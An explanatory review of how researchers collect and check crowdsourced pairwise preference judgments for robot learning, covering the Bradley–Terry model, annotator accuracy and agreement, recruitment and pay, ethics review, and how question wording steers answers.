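# Quality control for crowdsourced human preference judgments in robot learning

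## What a preference judgment of robot behaviour is

A preference judgment is a person's choice of the better of two pieces of robot behaviour. Robotics researchers collect hundreds or thousands of these judgments, often from crowdworkers who watch pairs of videos in a web browser and click on the one they prefer. They do this because much of what people want from a robot is easy to recognise but hard to write down. For example, anyone can see that one robot arm sets a plate down gently and another drops it, but writing a formula for "gently" that a computer can apply to camera images would take a separate research project.

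Quality control means checking whether the answers can be trusted. "Annotators" here means everyone who gives those answers, including crowdworkers, freelancers, contractors and the researchers themselves. Annotators can be careless or confused, but they can also disagree for good reasons.

### From a robot's attempt to a score

In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) taught a robot arm to move a slice of toast from a tray to a plate, either by scooping it up with a spatula or by picking it up in its gripper. The toast and the spatula start in different positions each time. The policy is the program that chooses the robot's actions from what it observes. Here it receives images from one camera on the wrist and another filming the scene from outside, and it sends motion commands to the joints. A rollout is one complete attempt at the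 task, usually on video. A segment is a short piece of a rollout, often a second or two long. Many studies show annotators segments, which take little time to watch, but Torne and colleagues showed whole rollouts side by side.

Researchers then use the answers to train a reward model, a function that scores behaviour to predict people's preference judgments. Torne and colleagues built theirs from a vision-language model, a network that takes in both images and text. For the toast task, annotators compared 295 pairs of rollouts, and the researchers adjusted the reward model until the rollouts annotators preferred tended to score higher than the ones they rejected. A reward model can then score any number of new rollouts without further human judgments, and researchers use those scores to train a better policy.

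### Two uses of the same answer

Researchers also use preference judgments to rank finished policies. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of roughly 150 methods for scoring robot behaviour, describes both uses and notes that they share the same two-video interface. An annotator may be unable to tell which purpose her answers serve, but a bad answer does different damage in each.

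The reward model is trained on many answers, so random errors partly cancel out, but errors that many annotators share do not. The reward model learns to score the wrongly preferred behaviour highly, and the policy is then trained to produce that kind of behaviour, including in situations that no annotator saw.

Even random errors can harm training. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, measured this effect with scripted annotators, programs that answer comparisons from a known reward function in place of people. One annotator was always right and another gave the wrong answer 10% of the time. Two prominent training algorithms of that period did fairly well when all the answers were correct but often did poorly when 10% were wrong. Algorithms have improved since then, and Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, report a training method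 that stays robust under noisy answers. Testing methods have changed less. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) still adapts B-Pref's artificial errors, with mistake rates of 10% and 20%, and *SPEAR* (2026) criticizes many systems and benchmarks for assuming a scripted annotator that never errs.

When preferences are used to rank policies, the evaluators' answers are themselves the measurement. In *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025), evaluators at seven universities ran pairs of policies on real robot arms, without knowing which policies they were running, and said which one did better. The paper ranks seven policies from 612 such comparisons. *RobotArena ∞* (Jangir, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies the same approach in simulation, with crowdworkers comparing paired videos, and collects more than 8,500 preferences over six policies.

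A misreading that the annotators share goes straight into a published ranking, where it is harder to catch than in a trained policy. A laboratory that trains a policy on bad answers can watch the robot fail, but a ranking based on bad answers looks like any other ranking. Atreya and colleagues checked their ranking by running every policy on every task that had come up, which took 4,284 robot episodes. Comparisons are attractive largely because they avoid that much work.

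### The Bradley–Terry model

Both uses commonly rest on one formula, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The Bradley–Terry model turns the difference between two items' scores into the probability that a person prefers one of them. For two segments $A$ and $B$, the score is the reward model's output summed over the segment:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{\exp(R_A)}{\exp(R_A) + \exp(R_B)}, \qquad R_A = \sum_t \hat r(o_t, a_t)$$

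Here $o_t$ is what the robot observes at step $t$, $a_t$ is the action it takes, and $\hat r$ is the reward model. For whole policies, each policy $i$ has a single positive strength $\theta_i$, and

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{\theta_i}{\theta_i + \theta_j}.$$

These are the same formula. If $\theta_i = \exp(s_i)$, the second depends only on $s_i - s_j$, just as the first depends only on $R_A - R_B$.

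For example, suppose the reward model scores the three steps of toast segment A at 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8, which sum to 2.0, and the three steps of toast segment B at 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5, which sum to 1.0. Since $e^2$ is about 7.39 and $e^1$ about 2.72, the model predicts that an annotator prefers A with probability 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 73%. The penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the annotator's actual answer, which is 0.31 if she chose A and 1.31 if she chose B. Training adjusts the reward model to minimize the total penalty over all answers.

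Suppose three finished policies have strengths 4, 2 and 1. The strongest beats the middle one in 67% of comparisons and the weakest in 80%. If one answer in five is a coin flip, the strongest policy beats the weakest in only 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 50% = 74% of comparisons, which corresponds to a strength ratio of about 2.8 instead of 4. With enough comparisons the ranking still comes out right, but the policies look more alike than they are, and it takes more answers to tell them apart. If the same fifth of the answers came from people who always prefer the faster robot, the ranking itself could change, and collecting more answers of the same kind would not correct it. The section on rankings covers how researchers fit such strengths and state their uncertainty.

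### The experiment of 2017

Much of this practice goes back to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), a study by researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind. They trained policies for eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari video games without giving them the tasks' built-in reward. Three processes ran at the same time. The policy acted and learned to earn more reward from the current reward model. Software picked pairs of segments from the policy's recent behaviour for a person to compare, favouring pairs on which several copies of the reward model disagreed. The reward model learned from the person's answers. The researchers asked for comparisons rather than scores because people found it much easier to make them consistently.

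Most of the people who compared robot behaviour for Christiano and colleagues were contractors who knew neither the simulated robots nor the algorithm. They received a one- or two-sentence description of each task and then compared several hundred to several thousand pairs of segments, each one to two seconds long. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, the description said that its centre should move to the right, with height as the tiebreaker. Contractors took 3 to 5 seconds per answer on average. The researchers counted "tie" as half a vote for each segment and discarded every "can't tell" answer.

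On the robot tasks they collected 700 human answers per task, which takes less than an hour at that speed. They compared the results with those of a scripted annotator that always chose the segment with the higher true reward. Depending on the task, it took between one and about two human answers to do the work of one scripted answer. But people did better than the script on Ant, a walking robot, because the instructions told contractors to prefer a robot that was standing upright, and this was a more useful hint than the bonus for staying upright in the task's own reward.

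On Atari, Christiano and colleagues used 5,500 human answers per game. On most games, these worked about as well as the same number of scripted answers or slightly worse, and often about as well as 3,300 scripted answers, which is 40% fewer. They suspected that the shortfall came from labelling errors, inconsistency between contractors who worked on the same training run, and the contractors' uneven pace, which could bunch the answers in a narrow part of the game. They did not separate the effects of these causes.

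The efficiency figures are rough. In the conference version, Christiano and colleagues report each human result from a single training run, while the scripted results average five runs on the robot tasks and three on Atari. One author gave the answers for two of the eight robot tasks because time was short, and progress on Hopper was irregular because one contractor did not follow the usual labelling schedule. One run per task is too few to separate the annotators' effect from chance in any gap between human and scripted results.

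People make slips at a roughly constant rate, however obvious the pair, but the Bradley–Terry model treats wrong answers as ever less likely as the gap in scores grows. If one robot runs and the other lies on its back, and their summed scores differ by 10, the model puts the chance of a wrong answer at about 1 in 22,000. A slip on that pair then carries a training penalty of 10, some thirty times that of the ordinary correct answer in the toast example. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the annotator answers at random. Under that assumption, the probability of a wrong answer never drops below 5%, and the penalty for the slip falls from 10 to 3.

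In later work, the performance gap between policies trained on human answers and those trained on scripted ones varied by task. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Uni-RLHF*, paid about 100 crowdworkers with no background in robotics, gave them worked examples, and discarded answers from people who did badly on a set that experts had also judged. With one common training algorithm and a simple reward model, policies for simulated walking and running robots averaged 73.3 points with the crowd's answers and 73.7 with scripted ones. On robot-hand tasks the crowd was further behind, at 49.3 against 53.5. On all five Atari games tested, the crowd's answers gave higher scores than scripted ones, though on some games only slightly. These policies learned from fixed recordings, unlike those in the 2017 study, so comparing the two studies does not isolate the effect of the filtering. The results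 do suggest that the 40% gap was specific to one way of collecting answers.

Recent robot studies often use small sets of preference judgments. In *PAWS* (2026), ten people each compared 50 pairs on each of two simulated tasks, giving 500 answers per task, so one careless annotator would supply a tenth of the data.

### Accuracy, consistency and agreement

Researchers judge answers by three measures that are easy to confuse. Accuracy is how often an annotator's answers match a reference answer. Consistency is how well one annotator's answers fit with each other, for example when the annotator sees the same pair twice. Agreement is how often different annotators give the same answer to the same pair.

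Suppose the instruction for the toast task is to prefer the rollout that leaves the toast intact on the plate and to ignore speed. Ana, Ben and Chloe each judge ten pairs, then judge the same ten again a week later. In eight of the pairs, only the faster rollout ruins the toast. In the other two, the faster rollout is also the better one. Ana and Ben skim the instruction and always choose the faster rollout. Chloe follows the instruction, but her attention wanders, and on four of the eight pairs where the faster rollout ruins the toast, she picks the wrong rollout in one of the two rounds.

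| Annotator | Accuracy (20 answers) | Consistency (10 repeated pairs) | Agreement with the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 20% | 100% | 100% with Ben, 40% with Chloe |
| Ben | 20% | 100% | 100% with Ana, 40% with Chloe |
| Chloe | 80% | 60% | 40% with each |

Ana and Ben are perfectly consistent, agree perfectly with each other, and are usually wrong. Chloe looks poor on both consistency and agreement, yet hers are the only answers worth having. A majority vote would side with Ana and Ben, and a rule that drops the odd one out would drop Chloe. High agreement can even go with no consistency at all. If Ana and Ben simply click on the left-hand video every time, and the researchers swap the two videos in the second round, the pair still agree on every answer while each of them contradicts every answer from the week before. (Raw percentages also flatter, since two coin-flippers agree half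 the time; agreement statistics correct for this.)

*Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) reviews 132 publications on annotation quality and argues against the common practice of treating agreement as proof of quality. Annotators can agree because they all misread a concept or an ambiguous instruction in the same way. The paper describes agreement as evidence of reliability, meaning that a measurement can be repeated, but as little evidence of validity, meaning that the measurement is correct.

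Accuracy comes closer to validity, but it depends on the quality of the reference answers. The standard versions of the robot tasks that Christiano and colleagues used in 2017 penalise large torques, the twisting forces at the joints. The team removed that penalty because a person watching a video cannot see torque. If the penalty had stayed, a careful contractor would have looked inaccurate on some pairs because of torques they could not see. Yuan and colleagues point to an earlier experiment in which experts often disagreed with scripted answers, and it is not clear that the experts were wrong.

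### Four reasons for a "wrong" answer

An answer may differ from the reference because the annotator slipped. Contractors in 2017 could answer with the arrow keys, left for one segment and right for the other, so pressing the wrong key chose the wrong segment. Slips are rare and random, so they occur on easy pairs as well as hard ones, and other people's answers tend to outvote them.

Ana and Ben misunderstood the task. An annotator who does this applies the same wrong rule every time, and an unclear instruction can lead a whole crowd to make the same mistake. Collecting more answers to the same instruction then only makes the wrong result look more certain.

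Some annotators click without watching, and their accuracy on two-way questions is near 50%. Lee and colleagues can simulate this with scripted annotators, which choose uniformly at random when their "rationality constant" is zero, but a real person in a hurry may well have a habit such as always clicking left. Careful annotators' answers can also look random when the questions are hard. The interface in *PAWS* had no tie button, so a conscientious annotator had to guess when two segments seemed equally good.

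The last reason annotators disagree is that they want different things. In the toast task, the robot may carry the toast in the gripper's fingers in one rollout, which is unhygienic, and use the spatula but drop the toast in another. Two attentive people who understand the task can prefer different rollouts without either making a mistake. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two sets of preference judgments about chatbot answers, in which annotators disagreed on more than 30% of the examples and pure error accounted for fewer than a quarter of those disagreements. Chatbot answers probably leave more room for taste than the question of whether toast is on a plate, so taste may well explain a smaller share of disagreements about robots. That assumption becomes less safe the more the question concerns how a robot did something.

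Torne and colleagues found evidence that the question annotators answer affects how well a robot learns. When they trained a toast policy on 295 answers to the single question of which rollout was better overall, it succeeded in none of its 20 test rollouts. With 1,492 answers to the same question, about five times as many, it succeeded in only 10%. When annotators instead compared 295 pairs separately on qualities they named themselves, such as speed, hygiene and neatness, the policy succeeded in 70%. Twenty rollouts is a small test, and separate qualities also give the policy more information to learn from, so cleaner answers may not explain the whole gain.

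Repeating questions helps separate real preferences from slips and random clicking. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), a benchmark of how people want robots to act in social situations, showed each participant 20 of its 1,800 scenarios a second time and gave less weight to people whose choices changed. Repetition cannot separate a real preference from a misunderstanding, because both produce consistent answers. To tell those apart, a researcher has to know why the annotator made the choice. Atreya et al. and Jangir et al. both ask for a written explanation with every preference, and Jangir et al. found that having to write one also made the answers more accurate.

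## Who the annotators are and how they are recruited and paid

Who annotators are and what they earn partly determine how often they slip, misread the task or click at random. Robotics researchers recruit them on open crowd platforms, through contracts with freelancers or standing teams, and from among their own colleagues and students. A crowd platform can supply forty strangers in a working day. Researchers have fewer colleagues to draw on, but colleagues can ask them in person what "better" means.

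### Where researchers find annotators

On Amazon Mechanical Turk, researchers post small paid tasks that any worker can take if they meet the researchers' conditions, which mostly concern country and track record. *PlaylistEval* (2026), a benchmark outside robotics, asked workers to choose between two written answers about very long videos. It admitted workers from five mostly English-speaking countries who had at least 1,000 approved tasks, an approval rate of 95% or more, and the "Masters" qualification, which Amazon grants for a long record of good work. These workers chose the answer that the researchers had built to be better in 93% of individual judgments.

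A worker's approval rate is the share of their past work that customers accepted, usually on tasks unrelated to robots. Researchers who need a particular skill can add their own test. *Completing Missing Annotation* (2026), a study of test data for search engines, required workers to score at least 90 on an English exam that imitated the real task.

Prolific, a platform for recruiting research participants, also lets researchers select people by background. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), a text-labelling study, accepted only people in the US or UK who spoke English as a first language and had attended college. In robotics, *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (2026) recruited 106 people on Prolific and excluded five who took more than 100 minutes. *OMNI-EPIC* (2024) used a similar platform, CloudResearch, to recruit 50 people, who watched videos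 of a simulated robot and judged whether it had completed its task. Researchers have little contact with workers on any of these platforms. Many workers stay for only a few minutes, and a researcher usually discovers a misunderstanding from the answers, after the worker has left.

Upwork is a marketplace where researchers can try out individual freelancers before hiring them. The documented examples come from language-model research, and robotics researchers seem to use it rarely if at all. Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, hired 23 freelancers to grade college application essays. They required native English and either a humanities degree or a job teaching humanities, and they tested everyone on essays of known quality. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how laboratories train language models, describes a 2022 Anthropic project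 that began mainly with Masters workers on Mechanical Turk and later added Upwork freelancers. The team had kept the most prolific Mechanical Turk workers without filtering on how well they agreed with others.

Robotics researchers who want trained judges tend to assemble small teams. *RoboGaze* (2026) is a benchmark for world models, which generate video predicting the results of a robot's actions. Its seven annotators had degree-level backgrounds in robotics, computer vision or mechanical engineering. They spent four hours learning the scoring rules and then judged 30 practice clips. That much training makes sense only for annotators who stay, because four hours at $15 an hour costs $60 per person and a typical crowdworker leaves after a few minutes.

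Each person's habits also matter more in a small team. *WorldPhy* (2026) collected more than 12,000 ratings from four people with robotics experience. A language model, GPT-6 Astra, wrote a reason for every fault the annotators had marked. When the model could not find a reason, the annotators watched the video again. *Event2Reward* (2026) had ten people annotate 8,146 rollouts from RoboArena without seeing the machine-made annotations. A review and an audit followed, and 14 rollouts still had unresolved information at the end.

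Companies also hire out whole teams. *FLORA* (2026) mentions Scale AI, which sells data collection and model-assisted annotation for robotics. Outside robotics, for example, a vendor supplied *UI-Vision* (2025) with 70 people, including quality specialists and managers, to record and label work in desktop software. The researchers reviewed the team's output closely during a pilot phase.

Colleagues and students are the easiest annotators to recruit. The 30 people who judged robot videos for *MIND-V* (2025) were volunteers with backgrounds in computer vision, robotics or related engineering. *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* (2025) recruited 42 students through email, flyers and word of mouth. Their median familiarity with robotics was 3 on a scale of 9, so annotators recruited at a university are not necessarily experts. *The Impact of VR and 2D Interfaces on Human Feedback*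 (2025), a study of preferences about robot navigation, paid each of its 32 participants a flat fee.

Researchers who work directly with annotators can notice problems they would miss on a crowd platform. In a language study, *Predicting Implicit Arguments in Procedural Video Instructions* (2025), one of three final-year PhD students struggled with the labelling even after a training session because they lacked linguistic expertise. The researchers rewrote the guidelines, held more training sessions and continued with the other two students.

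| Study | Annotators | What they judged | Reported pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| *PlaylistEval* | Mechanical Turk workers | Written answers about videos | $8.23 an hour |
| *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* | Prolific workers | Robot behaviour | $12 an hour |
| *OMNI-EPIC* | CloudResearch workers | Robot videos | $0.25 an answer, about $15 an hour |
| Pan and colleagues | Upwork freelancers | Essays | $25 an hour |
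| *RoboGaze* | Trained team | Generated robot videos | Above local research-assistant rates |
| *The Impact of VR and 2D Interfaces on Human Feedback* | Individual participants | Robot navigation | €15 each |
| *MIND-V* | Technical volunteers | Generated robot videos | Nothing |

The hourly rates leave out the platform's fee and the researcher's own time, which probably costs more than the annotators in a small study.

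### Crowdworkers against experts: GEAR and HuGE

Few robot studies have trained the same policy on answers from different kinds of people. *Autonomous Robotic Reinforcement Learning with Asynchronous Human Feedback* (Balsells, Torne and colleagues, 2023) did so with a system called GEAR. Annotators see two situations the robot has been in and say which is closer to the goal. GEAR fits a Bradley–Terry model to the answers to estimate each situation's distance from the goal. The robot then goes to a promising place it already knows how to reach and explores from there. The policy learns from where the robot actually ends up, so a wrong answer misdirects exploration but does not teach the robot that the wrong behaviour is good.

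The comparison used a simulated robot that had to travel between the two rooms farthest apart in a set of four. The researchers recruited Mechanical Turk workers with the Masters qualification and paid them $0.50 each to answer 12 questions, including four control questions with known answers. This took about two minutes, so the pay was about $15 an hour. Of 78 workers, 12 failed to meet the requirements, and the other 66 supplied 445 usable answers. If all 78 were paid, the total was $39 before Amazon's fee, or about 9 cents per usable answer.

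The researchers recruited the expert group, 29 people, through a mailing list at their institution. None had a connection to the project, and most were experts in computer science or robotics. Together they gave 752 answers. The team also trained policies on the answers of two individual annotators. One was an acquaintance with no technical background, who gave 327 answers, and the other was an expert who knew the algorithm well and gave 341.

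Balsells and colleagues report that non-expert answers did not degrade the navigation policy's performance, but they show only learning curves and do not state success rates or each group's accuracy. The groups differed in more than expertise, since the experts gave about 26 answers each and the crowdworkers about seven, and the crowdworkers had passed a filter. Judging which of two positions is closer to a goal also takes little robotics knowledge. The result supports using a screened crowd for easy spatial questions, with an algorithm designed to tolerate mistakes.

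The team then trained real robots with crowd answers, starting from about ten human-guided demonstrations per task. A wheeled robot learned to cross a furnished room with 453 answers from 40 workers over eight hours. Few laboratories could keep that many colleagues available for that long. An arm learned to push a bowl with 200 answers from 22 workers in one hour.

GEAR grew out of HuGE, which also uses people's answers only to guide exploration. In *Breadcrumbs to the Goal*, Torne, Balsells and colleagues (2023) tested HuGE on a simulated kitchen where an arm had to open a sliding cabinet, a microwave and a hinged cabinet in turn. They collected 2,678 answers from 109 non-experts in 13 countries. They suggested 30 comparisons per person, which took less than two minutes on average.

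The policy trained on these answers did better than one trained on the 1,670 answers of four annotators. It also beat a policy trained with a scripted annotator, and the researchers suggest that people's answers carried more information than the simple reward function they had written for the script. But the large group gave 60% more answers than the four annotators did, so the experiment cannot show whether the improvement over the smaller group came from variety or quantity. The researchers conclude only that a wider variety of feedback did no damage.

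HuGE's 109 annotators were unusual because they were unpaid acquaintances of the collaborators. Seventy-eight lived in the US or Spain, and 43 had a graduate or professional degree. People who give two minutes to help a friend have no financial reason to rush, so HuGE offers little evidence about how paid strangers would behave.

Crowd answers may cause more trouble when a reward model has to predict them directly. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) tested several learning methods on the crowd answers that Yuan and colleagues had published. No method predicted them well, and choosing informative pairs worked no better than choosing pairs at random. The paper suggests that the crowd may have held several different preferences, which the methods, designed for a single annotator, could not represent. It did not test this explanation against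 carelessness.

### Are ordinary users the right judges?

Jangir and colleagues defend their use of crowdworkers on the grounds that these evaluators are everyday people, "the very audience that robots are ultimately intended to serve". Their argument depends on the assumptions that a robot's quality is how well it satisfies the people it serves, that those people can judge this from a video, and that crowdworkers resemble them.

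The first assumption is strongest when the question is about how the robot behaves. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared pairs of segments, with each segment's total true reward displayed above it to help them decide unclear pairs. In some comparisons, most of them chose the segment with the lower total because the one with the higher total looked clumsy or roundabout. If the robot is meant to work around people, its clumsiness is a real defect that the reward function missed, though an engineer might call the volunteers' answers wrong.

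The second assumption fails when the fault is not visible. *CRED* (2026) asked people to compare routes for a robot that could drive over grass. It had to tell them that grass might use more energy, since a clip would show only a robot crossing a lawn. The joint torques in the 2017 study raised the same problem. A charger that stops a millimetre short of contact may also look plugged in, and neither a layperson nor an engineer could tell from an ordinary camera view. Jangir and colleagues acknowledge that simulators still model such fine contact poorly, and give the charger and socket as an example. Their crowd's answers are therefore little evidence of whether laypeople can judge precise assembly.

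Training helps with faults that are visible but easy to miss. *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (Cen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of descriptions of films, games and other videos, found that annotators mistook a hand on the right of the picture for the person's right hand. The same mistake would spoil an answer about a two-armed robot if the instruction named one arm. *WorldPhy* and *RoboGaze*, which needed judgments about physical plausibility, both chose people with technical backgrounds, but neither tested whether laypeople would have done worse.

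Whether the third assumption holds depends on the robot. Crowdworkers are poor stand-ins for surgeons or warehouse staff. They may reasonably represent the future owners of a household robot, although filters on country and approval rate exclude many of those owners.

Ordinary users have the best claim to decide whether a robot moves too fast or handles food unpleasantly. A sensor or a trained inspector should check whether a screw is tight, because that is a matter of fact. Telling laypeople about a hidden fault, as CRED did, helps somewhat, but it changes what their answers measure. CRED's instructions were meant to define a correct reward function, so the answers partly measure how well people applied the researchers' rule.

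### How pay affects effort

Mechanical Turk requires payment per task, which rewards speed. At GEAR's rate, a worker who takes two minutes to answer the 12 questions earns $15 an hour, while one who clicks through them in 30 seconds earns $60 an hour if the answers pass the control questions.

A fixed price can also underpay careful people. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022), which was not a robot study, paid $2.50 for a task expected to take 15 minutes, or $10 an hour. Workers took 21 minutes on average, including any breaks, which lowered the rate to about $7.14 an hour. *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022) dealt with this by timing workers with a script and paying a bonus to anyone who had earned less than $15 an hour.

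Hourly pay removes the reward for rushing, but the researcher then pays for slow work and idle time. Some researchers add a small payment for quality. *MRMR* (2025), a study of document and image search, paid annotators $7 an hour, adjusted by about 10% for quality, and recommended that they answer no more than ten questions a day to reduce pressure.

Paying a bonus for accuracy requires a way to check whether an answer is correct. In *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (2024), people were paid $0.81 to play a short game with a language model and earned a bonus if the game succeeded. Preference judgments have no such outcome to check, and if researchers reward agreement with the majority instead, annotators earn more by guessing what others will choose. In the toast example, Ana and Ben would receive the bonus, while Chloe, who followed the instruction, would often miss it.

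Cen and colleagues used a more careful scheme for their video descriptions. They selected the top 3% of more than 600 applicants and gave them a month of paid training. Annotators earned a bonus when a reviewer found no errors, and reviewers earned one for valid corrections. Because the reviewers' bonus gave them a reason to find fault, annotators could see every correction and appeal to the researchers. A model trained on the reviewed work picked the better of two descriptions 89.8% of the time, against 73.1% for one trained on the same kind of work before review. That gain includes the effect of the corrections themselves, so it does not isolate the effect of the bonuses.

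Evidence on whether higher pay improves the quality of answers is mixed. *The Hidden Cost of Using Amazon Mechanical Turk for Research* (2021) reviews earlier studies and reports that most found no link between pay and quality, although low pay slowed recruitment. A smaller number found that higher pay improved quality. None of these studies involved judging robot videos, where attention may matter more because a fault can last a fraction of a second. Robotics researchers have apparently not tested the effect directly by giving the same pairs to similar workers under different pay schemes.

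### What ethics review requires

Most universities have a committee that reviews research on people, called an institutional review board in the US. MIT's board approved both the GEAR and HuGE studies. Low-risk studies can qualify for a lighter category of review. The board for *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* classed the study as exempt, and the researchers had described its risks as no worse than boredom or fatigue.

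Some researchers decide for themselves that they don't need ethics approval. *Completing Missing Annotation* did not apply for it, on the grounds that the risk was minimal and the workers were anonymous. An internal review classed *RoboGaze* as work without human subjects because it used only generated video. *PAWS* argued that it was studying the robot's behaviour and that its ten annotators served only as labellers. That argument is weaker when a study also measures the annotators, as quality control often does, for example by recording their age, scoring their accuracy or publishing how often they contradict themselves.

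Conferences also set requirements. NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, uses a checklist, reproduced in *RoboAlign-R1* (2026), to ask for the full instructions given to annotators, screenshots where applicable, and details of pay. Its code of ethics says workers should receive at least the minimum wage of the data collector's country, so a US laboratory that hires abroad should still pay at least the US minimum. The federal minimum is low, at $7.25 an hour, and *Completing Missing Annotation* paid $7.50.

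## What annotators are asked and what they are shown

The same annotators can answer differently if researchers change the instructions or screenshots that NeurIPS asks them to publish. If a researcher asks which of two clips is better, one careful annotator may choose the clip where more good things happen, and another the clip where the robot makes better decisions.

### Two meanings of "better"

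*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the ambiguity with a delivery game. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains policies on people's judgments.) A vehicle drives around a grid of streets. It loses one point for every move and gains one for a coin and 50 for reaching its destination, which ends the game. Annotators see two short segments that start in the same place. In one, the vehicle picks up a coin but makes poor progress. In the other, it collects fewer points but takes the best route.

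Suppose the destination is ten moves away. In the detour segment, the vehicle drives three moves in the wrong direction and finds a coin on the third, for a total of −2 points. In the direct segment, it drives three moves towards the destination and finds nothing, for a total of −3.

The partial return of a segment $\sigma$ is the sum of the rewards inside it, $R_\sigma = \sum_t r_t$. The partial-return model assumes that people compare these sums:

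$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(R_A - R_B))}$$

This is another form of the Bradley–Terry formula for segments. It predicts a 73% probability that an annotator prefers the detour, because −2 is one point higher than −3.

Regret measures how far the robot's actions fell short of the best ones available. Let $V^*(s)$ be the most reward the vehicle can still expect to collect from situation $s$, and $Q^*(s,a)$ the most it can still expect if it first takes action $a$. An action that is as good as any other has no regret, and a worse one has positive regret:

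$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_t \left[ V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t) \right], \qquad P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(\text{regret}(B) - \text{regret}(A)))}$$

If the game involves no chance, the regret of a segment is the best total available at its start minus the best total still possible at its end. The best total at the start is 50 − 10 = 40.

| Segment | Points in the segment | Most points still to come | Best possible total | Regret |
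|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detour for the coin | −2 | 37 | 35 | 5 |
| Direct route | −3 | 43 | 40 | 0 |

The regret model therefore predicts that an annotator prefers the detour less than 1% of the time, which is the opposite of what the other model predicts for the same annotator, goals and pair.

A reward model can learn the wrong rewards if annotators judge on a different basis than the one used in training. Suppose an annotator chooses the direct route because it is the better decision, although it scores −3 and the alternative scores −2. If training treats her choice as a comparison of points, it will adjust the rewards to favor the direct route. The model may then give coins too low a value, or assign points to driving in that direction in itself.

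Knox and colleagues proposed the regret model in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) and found that it described people's answers better than partial return did. It also did better in the newer experiments, where three groups of Prolific workers answered a neutral question. The regret model matched 69% to 73% of their answers, and the partial-return model matched 54% to 60%. The difference is probably smaller for a simulated runner, because moving fast is both the good outcome and the good decision.

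Researchers can avoid much of the ambiguity by showing whole rollouts. No reward is left to collect once a task is over, so both models rank two complete attempts from the same starting point the same way, provided luck plays no part. With real robots, luck often does play a part. If a robot throws the toast across the table and it happens to land on the plate, the outcome is good even though the decision was bad. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues add a third model for such cases, called change in expected return. It adds the reward collected in the segment to the best expected reward from the segment's end, then subtracts the best expected reward from the segment's start. Under this model, the robot gets credit for the lucky throw, whereas under regret the throw counts as a mistake.

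### Three ways to steer the answers

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested whether they could bring people's answers closer to the preference model that the software assumes. Every annotator first learned the scoring rules and practised driving the vehicle. The researchers then measured conformity, the share of answers that match what the preference model predicts for someone who makes no mistakes. They also trained reward models on the answers and counted how often those reward models led to near-optimal driving.

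In the first experiment, 39 Mechanical Turk workers saw each segment's partial return next to it, labelled "score", and 43 saw its regret, labelled "opportunity cost". A control group of 42 saw no numbers. Everyone answered the same question about which segment showed better behaviour, for 35 to 50 pairs. Nobody told them to use the numbers, but conformity rose by 27 percentage points for partial return and 20 for regret. Displaying the numbers requires knowing the true reward function, which a researcher who needs preference judgments usually doesn't have, so this experiment mainly shows how easily a display can influence people's judgments.

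In the second experiment, groups of ten Prolific workers learned to calculate one of the two quantities. They practiced on several segments with feedback, then judged six pairs without guidance. They read a detailed example and judged six more pairs with feedback, then read a warning about how not to choose and judged a final six. Each person then judged 50 pairs on a map reserved for this test. Conformity rose to about 75% for both models. However, people trained on partial return had to say which path had the highest "score so far", while the control group had to say which path they preferred, so the results don't separate the effect of the training from that of the wording.

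The third experiment changed only the question, with nine people per group. The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" The question meant to encourage partial return was "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and the one meant to encourage regret was "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The partial-return question raised conformity by about 10 points. The regret question had no clear effect, perhaps because people already tended to judge decisions.

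| What changed | Target model | Conformity, control group | Conformity, steered group | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers on screen | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% | Better |
| Numbers on screen | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% | Better |
| Training, same game | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% | Worse |
| Training, same game | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% | Better |
| Training, new game | Partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% | Better |
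| Training, new game | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% | Better |
| Question only | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% | Better |
| Question only | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% | Better |

The one "worse" result has a mathematical explanation. Most pairs showed two segments of three moves each. Adding the same constant to the reward for every move raises both sums equally, so the predicted answer stays the same. Such pairs therefore cannot determine whether a move should lose a point or earn one, and if the learned rewards make moves earn points, the best policy is to drive around forever. Pairs in which one vehicle reaches the destination early would resolve this, because that segment contains fewer moves. The researchers had generated the segments at random and lacked such pairs. When they added 50 with scripted answers, the learned rewards improved. Any robot study that compares clips of equal length has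 the same limitation. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues shifted their learned rewards to average zero, noting that the comparisons left the overall level undetermined.

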